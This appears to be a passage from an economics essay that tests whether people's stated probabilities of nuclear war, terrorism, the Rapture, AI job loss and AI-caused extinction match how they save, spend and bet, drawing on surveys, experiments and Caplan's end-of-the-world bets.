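Slemrod first looked for this effect in American history. No pollster had asked the public the same question throughout the postwar years, so he used the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints to show how close its editorial board thinks the world is to nuclear war. He compared the clock with private saving, by households and companies, from 1948 to 1979. With income, wealth and unemployment held constant, the saving rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight than at twelve minutes to midnight. The saving rate averaged 10.2% over the period.

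The editors changed the clock only eight times in those 32 years. Saving also moved in long swings, and two slow series can easily rise and fall together by chance. In one of Slemrod's four versions of the test, the relation was no longer distinguishable from zero once he controlled for the age of the population, taxes and defense spending. He wrote that the evidence was not decisive. The clock also measures the opinion of a few experts, so we would learn little about the public's stated probabilities from even a real relation.

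Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared saving rates with the public's own estimates of the chance of world war in twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1981 to 1984. Without controls, a country where the share of people who put that chance at 50% or higher was 10 percentage points larger saved 2.5 points less of its income. The difference rose to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 0.5, when he controlled for economic growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions, and how many men over 65 still worked. Slemrod's published version (1990) covered nineteen countries and gave the same estimate.

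The estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests, because it comes from only twenty countries. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, assuming their averages were more reliable. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is compatible with no effect. Leaving out the United States, where people feared war most and saved little, gave 4.3 points, so the result doesn't depend only on that country. But he was estimating six effects from twenty observations, and when he left out fear of war, none of the other five could be distinguished from zero. He also reports that the results changed drastically when he kept only the twelve countries from an earlier study.

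Countries also differ in ways that his equation omits, such as how easily households can borrow or how the tax system treats interest. If borrowing were easiest where people feared war most, his estimate of the effect of fear would include the effect of easy borrowing. "World war" may also mean different things in different languages. Over 60% of Americans thought such a war would involve nuclear weapons, but people elsewhere may have imagined a more limited war that would be less damaging to their savings.

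The size of the estimate is its least believable feature. Suppose one person in ten comes to expect a world war and nobody else changes their mind. For the country's saving rate to fall by 4.1 percentage points, that tenth of the population would have to cut its saving by 41% of its income, assuming it earns an average share. The countries in the comparison saved about 15% of their income, so these people would have to stop saving and also borrow or draw from their wealth about a quarter of their income every year. The required cut would be smaller if everyone else had also become somewhat more afraid, but it would still be hard to reconcile with Slemrod's own model.

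Between 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans who put the chance of world war at 50% or more fell by 23 points. If the saving rate rises by 4.1 points for every 10-point fall in that share, it should have risen by about 9 points, roughly doubling. Instead, American saving fell over the 1980s. Other changes may have pushed it down, but they would have had to more than offset the predicted rise.

Comparing individuals avoids many of these problems, because people in the same country share its banks, taxes and language. Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey did this in 1985. Slemrod reports that they found no consistent relation between fear of war and saving in the national figures of several advanced countries, but that among Americans who saved at all, those who feared nuclear war more saved less. Russett and Slemrod then ran telephone surveys in April and October 1990. The more likely people said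 nuclear war was, the less likely they were to be saving rather than running down their savings. Their saving had also fallen more, or risen less, than other people's, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving.

These relations remained when Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. That makes general gloom a weaker explanation, although no list of controls can measure temperament fully. General gloom also doesn't easily explain why people who feared nuclear war saved less, since a person who is anxious about everything should also fear illness and unemployment, and those fears are reasons to save more.

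There are other possible explanations. A household that is short of money runs down its savings and may become more fearful in general. Some people may want to spend and use the threat of war as an excuse. One of the studies in Fiske's review describes a group of "hedonists" who thought nuclear war likely and believed that this justified immediate gratification. They fit Slemrod's theory, but we can't tell whether they had stopped saving because they expected a war or had adopted the belief because it suited them. The surveys of individuals are therefore moderately good evidence that people's answers about nuclear war were related to how they planned for the future, but they don't support the huge effect found in the comparison of countries.

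### Dangers that people expect to survive

Slemrod's prediction depends on what people think would happen to them. A war that leaves them alive but poorer is a reason to spend less now. Gorodnichenko, Georgarakos and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending*, studied this kind of fear in the European Central Bank's survey of consumers in eleven countries. In three rounds between September 2024 and March 2025, they randomly assigned people to suppose that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would last a few more months, about another year, or three years and possibly longer. They avoided an ordinary information experiment, which gives people true facts, because the wars were so prominent in the news that few such facts would have changed people's minds.

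People who imagined the war lasting three more years or longer were nearly 50 percentage points more likely than those who imagined an early end to expect prices to rise as a result, and almost 40 points less likely to expect faster economic growth. They also expected to be worse off themselves and said they would spend less over the next year. Respondents were randomly assigned to imagine a longer or shorter war, so differences in temperament can't explain these results. They were only predicting how they would react, but Gorodnichenko and colleagues also found that households that had become more worried about world events actually spent less.

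Fear of war went with less saving in Slemrod's studies and with less spending in the European survey. These results needn't conflict, because most Americans in the 1980s thought they would die if a nuclear war happened, while Europeans in 2024 were thinking of wars abroad that would raise their bills and taxes. A researcher who knew only that both groups were afraid could not have predicted what either would do. The share of Americans who thought they would probably not survive a nuclear war also rose, from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the 1980s, so the same stated chance of war should have discouraged saving more in the later period. Slemrod's comparison with the Doomsday Clock does not adjust for this change, although some versions of it adjust for the growth of the Soviet arsenal.

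Terrorism is another danger that most people expect to survive. *Household Economic Decisions under the Shadow of Terrorism* (Christelis and Georgarakos, 2009) used questions that the HRS put to more than 17,000 Americans, mostly aged 50 and over, in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. The median answer for the chance that they would be a victim of bioterrorism within five years was 10%, and the average was 19%. The median for an attack somewhere in the country that directly affected at least 100 people was 60%. The medians imply that if such an attack came, a given person would have about a one-in-six chance of being a victim.

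These answers are implausible as forecasts. A 10% chance within five years is a hazard of about 2.1% a year, which is close to the chance that a 65-year-old American man would die of any cause in a year in the early 1990s. But at least a quarter of respondents said zero, and when the HRS asked them whether they meant more or less than one in a million, the vast majority said less. Some people therefore used the percent scale to express a precise, very small probability, while others gave a number that would make bioterrorism one of the main threats to their lives.

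Households in which women felt that September 11 had shaken their sense of safety behaved somewhat differently from others. They were less likely to invest in stocks, even after Christelis and Georgarakos controlled for depression, education, wealth and general attitude to risk. They spent less on travel, cinemas and gyms and more on their cars and homes, but their total spending on everyday goods and services didn't change. The women were also more likely to buy life insurance, which makes sense only if someone survives to collect the payment.

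These choices make sense if people think they can partly avoid the danger by staying at home. They are much weaker evidence that people believed the percentages, because someone who thinks the risk is one in 100,000 but finds airports frightening might make the same changes. The results for stocks also come mainly from how insecure people felt, not from the chance they stated. Fear affected people's views on other subjects too. The University of Michigan's *How America Responds (Part 1)* (2001) found that, in the weeks after September 11, people whose sense of personal safety had suffered most were much less optimistic about the economy. An attack on that scale was a good reason to expect a weaker economy, but that reason should have applied equally to people who felt safe.

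### The end of the world on May 21, 2011

Researchers can't offer survey respondents a bet on nuclear war, because no date would ever settle it. Harold Camping, an elderly American preacher and president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, did give dates for the end of the world. He calculated from the Bible that the Rapture, when God takes the saved to heaven, would come on May 21, 2011. Earthquakes would strike that day, everyone left behind would suffer for five months, and God would destroy the whole creation on October 21. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

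In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) point out that anyone who holds this belief should consider money payable after May 21 worthless, since she will be either in heaven or in a ruined world. On May 8 and 15, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and invited people who were leaving to take a survey. For comparison, they did the same on May 14 outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe that Judgment Day is near, but their church teaches that nobody can know the date.

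The final sample was 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists. The researchers had dropped four others from the Family Radio group, two because they turned out to be only observers and two, a mother and daughter, because they had discussed their answers. Each participant received $5 in cash for taking part and then chose privately between another $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks. The form showed 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now.

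Coin tosses then determined whether the choice counted, with a probability of 50% for some participants and 6% for others. If it counted, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. Participants who had circled the amount on the ball received a check for that amount, which they could cash four weeks later. The others received a $5 check they could cash immediately. People do best by circling exactly the amounts they prefer to an immediate $5, because their choices determine which payments they accept but not which ball is drawn.

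| | Followers of Camping | Seventh-day Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 29 |
| Median of the smallest later payment accepted | More than $500 | $7 |
| Average | $487, counting refusals of every amount as $500 | About $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers refused to wait for any amount up to $500, and the other would wait for $200. The Adventists' answers were similar to those people usually give in laboratory studies of patience.

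We can calculate how strongly the followers must have believed the prophecy. Let s be the chance that a person gives to the world carrying on as normal after May 21, and suppose that waiting four weeks reduces the value of money by as much for her as for the median Adventist, to 5/7 of its face value. The smallest later payment v that she would accept then satisfies

5 = (5/7) × s × v.

If v is at least $500, s is at most 1.4%, so she is at least 98.6% sure that the prophecy is true. Even the follower who accepted $200 must have been about 96.5% sure. These figures assume that people weigh gains in proportion to their size. Augenblick and colleagues show that a cautious person who has more than $500 would have to be even surer.

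Pretending also cost much more than in the inflation experiment, where it cost about 15 cents on average. Someone who circled every amount above $5 could expect $79 if her choice counted, so refusing them all would then cost her $74 on average. A follower who privately expected an ordinary summer but pretended otherwise on the anonymous form therefore gave up about $37 on average if her choice had a 50% chance of counting, and between $4 and $5 if it had a 6% chance.

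Distrust or confusion can't easily explain the refusals, because the Adventists filled in the same form and were willing to wait for a check from the same strangers. Distrust alone would explain the difference only if Camping's followers thought the researchers had less than a 2% chance of paying. The sample also wasn't limited to the most extreme believers. About half of those who read the consent form declined to take part, and some members of both groups objected that the task resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may have stayed away.

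Camping's followers thought that salvation required complete faith, so their choices may not reveal how likely they thought the predicted end was. A woman with some doubts may have refused the $500 because circling it would have been an act of doubt, which she feared might keep her from being saved. Her refusal would then express a commitment for which she gave up real money, rather than an estimate of 98.6%.

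In Augenblick and colleagues' theory, which centers on a version of this idea, people can choose to believe fully in return for the hope of heaven, accepting that the belief will lead them into bad financial decisions if the world doesn't end. Fewer people should choose to believe as those decisions become more costly. To test this, the researchers varied the chance that a follower's choice about the money would count, but followers facing a 50% chance refused the money as consistently as those facing 6%. The experiment had only 23 people, so it could have detected only a large effect. Research ethics rules also prevented the researchers from offering more, so they couldn't find out whether the followers would have turned down $5,000 or $5 million.

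Some followers had more than $5 at stake. Newspapers reported that believers were emptying their bank accounts and closing their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were making similar decisions. Together with the refusals, this is good evidence that most of them planned their lives around the prophecy, whether we call that a belief or a complete commitment to act on one.

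The world did not end on May 21, so the followers who had said they were certain got the worst possible score, a squared gap of 1. Willingness to give up money can show that a person means what she says, but not that she has good grounds for saying it. Camping had derived the date from the year he assigned to Noah's flood and a verse that compares a day to a thousand years, and his followers had no private knowledge of the sort a patient has about her own health.

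Afterwards, Augenblick and colleagues read 1,538 messages on an online forum about the prophecy. A few hours after the predicted moment passed in the first time zones, members began to propose corrections, usually to a time less than a day away. The moderator wrote a 6,600-word essay arguing for midnight in Jerusalem, and members soon endorsed it in eight other messages. When midnight had passed there too, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. The corrections continued until May 23, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. The members did respond to what had happened, but they changed only the predicted time and kept the rest of the prophecy.

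The Adventists' answers show how much the test depended on people expecting the end by a particular date. On average, they put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40%, which is higher than the chance people in Pittsburgh gave for nuclear war. If they expected to live another 40 years, that is a chance of about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% over four weeks. Someone who fully believed this would want only about half a cent extra to wait four weeks for $5. We therefore can't tell from the Adventists' willingness to wait for $7 whether they meant their 40%.

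## Surveys and behavior concerning AI: job loss and extinction

Researchers can check whether workers who fear losing their jobs to AI later lose them, as they have done with ordinary fears of job loss. They can't check forecasts of human extinction caused by AI this way, so they can only study what people say in different surveys and what they do with their money.

### Fear of losing a job to AI

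In December 2024 and December 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions about AI to the New York Fed's monthly survey of household heads. The share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, according to the Boston Fed's *AI-related job-loss fears up sharply, more workers expect to save less*. No worker with a doctorate had expressed this fear in 2024, but 14% did a year later. Sixty percent of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of jobs in their industry.

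The 10% figure for workers' own jobs and the 60% figure for their industries can both be right. If one in six workers loses her job to AI in every industry where workers expect cuts, 60% of workers are right about their industry and 10% lose their job. But the workers only said whether they were worried, not how likely they thought the loss was, so nobody can test whether their answers are calibrated. Even checking who lost a job would leave some doubt, because employers don't have to say whether AI was the reason for a layoff.

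The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year. The comparison held income, age and many other characteristics equal. Economists expect the opposite, that people who fear a loss of income will save more while they can, which they call precautionary saving.

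The economists suggest that some worried workers were already short of money, or soon expected to be, and so couldn't save more. In December 2025, 41% of workers said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. When the economists controlled for this, the link between AI fears and saving became slightly weaker and less certain. They had also controlled for whether a worker's saving rate had recently fallen, so a run of bad luck or lasting pessimism is less likely to explain the link.

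Another possible explanation is that the question asked how much workers expected to save. A worker who thinks she will be unemployed by summer should expect to save less, because she will be living partly on her savings. Danish households that lost a job covered half of the missing income this way. If the worried workers reasoned like this, the 8 points are a sign that they believed in the danger. The question also asked about the change from this year to next, so a worker who had already cut back on spending in 2025 might expect to save less in 2026 only because she had saved so much the year before.

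The Boston Fed economists had data on these workers' plans but did not observe how much they went on to save. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop used bank balances in the Netherlands and found that households with a higher stated chance of job loss saved more.

In May and June 2024, Aoki, Park and colleagues ran an experiment to try to change what about 4,100 full-time employees in the United States and Japan believed about AI and jobs (*Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Bank for International Settlements, 2025). Some respondents read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, while others read the same sentence with 47%. The original studies had estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which is a weaker claim. Before reading the estimate, the median respondent expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 30% within ten years.

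The information hardly changed these estimates. In both countries, respondents moved about 10% of the way from their own ten-year estimate to the figure they read. In Andre and colleagues' inflation experiment, Americans moved 60 to 80% of the way to a professional forecast. People may hold firmer views about AI and jobs than about inflation. Respondents also had good reason to discount the sentence they read, because it named no author and no date by which AI would replace the jobs.

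In Japan, raising the estimate of job replacement led people to expect higher inflation and made them more willing to use AI at work. Aoki and colleagues think the Japanese respondents expected that more investment in AI would push up prices. In the United States, raising the estimate had neither effect, although it made workers expect weaker demand for their own jobs.

The size of the inflation effect is doubtful. According to the paper, each extra point of job replacement expected within a year raised the one-year inflation forecast by 0.26 percentage points. A worker who raised her estimate by 10 points would then add 2.6 points to her inflation forecast, which is hard to believe. Aoki and colleagues had converted the inflation answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and if the 0.26 refers to hundredths of that scale, she would add only about 0.3 points. Even the smaller figure is unreliable,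 because beliefs barely changed, and dividing by such a small change turns a slight chance difference in outcomes into a large estimate.

### What the public says about extinction

Researchers still rely on the Rethink Priorities survey of June 2023 for the public's stated probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) cites it as evidence that the public's estimates vary widely. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the survey may not reflect what Americans would say today.

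The median of the 2,407 answers was 15% and the average 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. Rethink Priorities warned against summarising such answers with a single number. It also cautioned that respondents may not grasp what different percentages imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on the wording of the question.

An earlier survey supports the warning about wording. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked another sample to choose a phrase instead of a number, and an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinion was much the same in June, the least worried 66% must include some people who gave the median answer of 15%, so the same person could call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a 15% chance. The comparison is loose, because the April survey asked about the next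 10 and 50 years, and the June respondents read a statement, signed by prominent people in AI, that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Many respondents who gave extinction a high probability were not very worried about AI in their daily lives. In the June survey, 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all about its effects on their daily lives, and about half gave extinction a chance of 15% or more, so at least 18% must be in both groups. Their answers can't simply have expressed everyday worry. They may have calmly believed in a distant danger, or they may have had no view and picked a number.

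The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risk, found that many people who were asked for the chance of extinction gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no such danger from AI. It therefore prefers to ask people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share of Americans who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, and the organization reported 34% in a later survey in 2026. Each survey had only 300 respondents, so chance could easily shift any of these figures by 5 points, but it could not produce the whole rise. However, the question measures how readily AI comes to mind, and a person can name AI third while thinking the danger is minute.

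Other recent surveys have asked whether people think a catastrophe will happen, without asking for a probability. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, about a quarter of the random sample invited. Of these, 34% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans. Some respondents therefore seem to expect machines that escape human control but never match people at every job. That view is coherent if they imagine a superintelligent machine that can't do some manual work, such as plumbing. But some may have agreed with the first statement because it sounded ominous, without connecting it to the second.

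In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% called extinction likely but did not name AI.

These voters may have meant what they said about extinction even though they didn't name AI as an issue. They may expect extinction to come long after the next election, or doubt that politicians can prevent it, much as Americans in the 1980s saw little point in signing petitions about nuclear war. The result doesn't fit well with expressive answering, because voters who called extinction likely only to show their alarm about AI could easily have shown it again by naming AI as an issue. Guessing explains the pattern better, since a voter who had never considered the question might call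 extinction "likely" and then forget about it.

Some people may instead repeat a number they have heard. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. A respondent who remembers Hinton's estimate has a previously formed expectation and can give the same answer in every survey, although she has never estimated the risk herself. She may still sincerely believe it, since relying on an expert is a reasonable way to form a belief about an unfamiliar subject.

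If people borrowed their numbers from others, their answers would agree more closely than their own judgments do. Kauk found an extreme case of such agreement when he put the question to 241 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Among 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from zero to 70%, with a median of 5%. Kauk thinks the models' answers mostly reflect what people have written, including published surveys. Close agreement on a number is therefore poor evidence that each respondent arrived at it independently.

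### One evening at Harvard

People's estimates can also change within a couple of hours. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke publicly at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the event.

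Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely without outside interference. The average answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% by midpoints. This overstates how much people moved, because the ranges are wide and the middle respondent crossed from one into the next.

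| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | Respondents | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a talk about extinction, so their answers don't show what the public thinks. They are better evidence of how people change their estimates. People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more, as they should if they were less sure of their first answer. Andre and colleagues found the same for inflation, but much of that change faded within three days, and Kestin and Soares did not ask their audience again. Some respondents may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

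### What belief in extinction implies for saving

If people believe their percentages, they should value money in the distant future a little less, by an amount that depends on the annual hazard, calculated with the same formula as for nuclear war. An answer of 15% by 2100 implies a hazard of 0.2% a year, which reduces the weight of a payoff 30 years away by only about 6%.

The table compares this with other estimates, including those of forecasters on the website Metaculus and of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026, the Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Axios reports that Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

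| Stated chance | Annual hazard | Reduction in the weight of a payoff 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3% by 2100 (Metaculus, AI only) | 0.04% | 1% |
| 15% by 2100 (median American, 2023) | 0.2% | 6% |
| 26% by 2100 (average American answer, 2023) | 0.4% | 11% |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's lower bound) | 1.1% | 27% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.9% | 87.5% |

These figures assume the danger is the same every year. A respondent may instead think AI will either kill everyone within 20 years or never do so. If she puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%, a payoff 30 years away loses 15% of its weight. It can't lose more than that, because her answer implies at least an 85% chance that humanity survives to any date before 2100.

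A researcher would struggle to detect such a small effect. In Slemrod's model of saving under the threat of nuclear war, a 6% chance of dying in the catastrophe within 30 years would lower the saving rate by roughly 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Suppose the true effect is 1 point and household saving rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. A researcher would need about 6,300 people who say 15% and another 6,300 who say zero to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half the variance in the answers is random error, the measured difference shrinks to half a point and the researcher needs four times as many people.

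If someone who gives a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 hasn't changed how much they save, that is therefore almost no evidence that they are insincere. It would be much stronger evidence if they gave a 50% chance within ten years.

A few people with very high estimates seem to have stopped saving for retirement. Wong (2025) reported in *The Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Soares doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason. These are anecdotes about two people who have built their careers on the danger, and a researcher who fears AI but still pays into a pension would have been less newsworthy. Still, they show that some people act on a high estimate at a possible financial cost to themselves.

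Even then, extinction may not be the only reason. Hendrycks also told Wong that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings. Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement, though *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) disputes this. Someone who stops saving may therefore be expecting either extinction or abundance. Mass unemployment, by contrast, is a reason to save more, so a person who fully believes in both extinction and mass unemployment may hardly change her total saving.

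### Bets on extinction

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays his opponent in advance. Caplan (2017) gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. If it has, he will have had the use of the $100 beforehand. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Greg Colbourn $250 on similar terms, with $500 to be repaid by the same date.

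We can work out how likely extinction must seem for such a deal to be attractive. Suppose the pessimist repays k dollars after T years for each dollar she receives now, and would otherwise want a yearly return of r, after inflation, to wait for money. She gains from the bet if her stated chance p of extinction by then satisfies

p > 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/k.

With a return of 2%, the threshold is about 35% for Yudkowsky's 13-year bet and about 46% for Colbourn's bet, which lasts four years or less. With a return of 5.5%, Yudkowsky's threshold falls to zero, because money doubles in 13 years at that rate. Caplan therefore saw his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%.

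The bets are weaker evidence of belief than the thresholds suggest. The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. Someone who can borrow $250 for four years at 5% after inflation will owe about $304 if the world survives, while Colbourn will owe $500. However likely she thinks extinction is, she would do better to take such a loan, or to spend some of her savings if she has any.

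The bet therefore makes financial sense only for a pessimist who has no savings and can't borrow cheaply. Others may accept it to publicise their view, or for fun. Yudkowsky wrote that he proposed his bet because Caplan always won his bets and he himself had just lost two, so he hoped to use Caplan's luck to humanity's advantage. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of the odds. Refusals are also weak evidence of what people believe. Caplan notes that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him for nine years, but most people who believed in the danger had cheaper ways to get $100.

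Caplan has a better argument about borrowing. He thinks people who expect AI to destroy the world would "obviously" borrow heavily to enjoy their final years if they took their view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. For someone who otherwise values spending equally at all dates, though, borrowing to spend more now makes sense only if the annual chance of extinction is higher than the interest rate after inflation. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 15% by 2100 would have reason to borrow only at a rate below about 0.2% after inflation, which no bank offers.

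Even a 50% chance of extinction within ten years barely justifies borrowing to spend now. At 7% interest after inflation, a borrower would owe $1.97 in ten years for each dollar borrowed, with a 50% chance of having to pay it, so the expected cost is 98 cents. If the world survives, she would also have to repay the loan when she needs the money and has already spent it. If she thinks people can still prevent the catastrophe, she may prefer to spend her money on that. Caplan's argument works against more extreme claims. A 99% chance within ten years implies a hazard of 46% a year, far above the interest on most credit cards, so someone who states that probability but never considers borrowing probably doesn't believe it.

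Researchers could test beliefs better by offering the money themselves, as Augenblick and colleagues did before the predicted Rapture of May 2011. They could offer people a choice between $100 today and a larger sum in ten years. A person who wants a 6% yearly return would wait for $179. If she also believed in a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, she would want $183, and ordinary differences in patience would hide the extra $4. If she believed in a 50% chance within ten years, she would want $358, a difference researchers could detect in a fairly small sample. They would still need a comparison group that trusted them equally to pay in ten years. They would also have to ask what people expect to earn by then, because someone who thinks AI will make her rich would also place less value on receiving $179 later.
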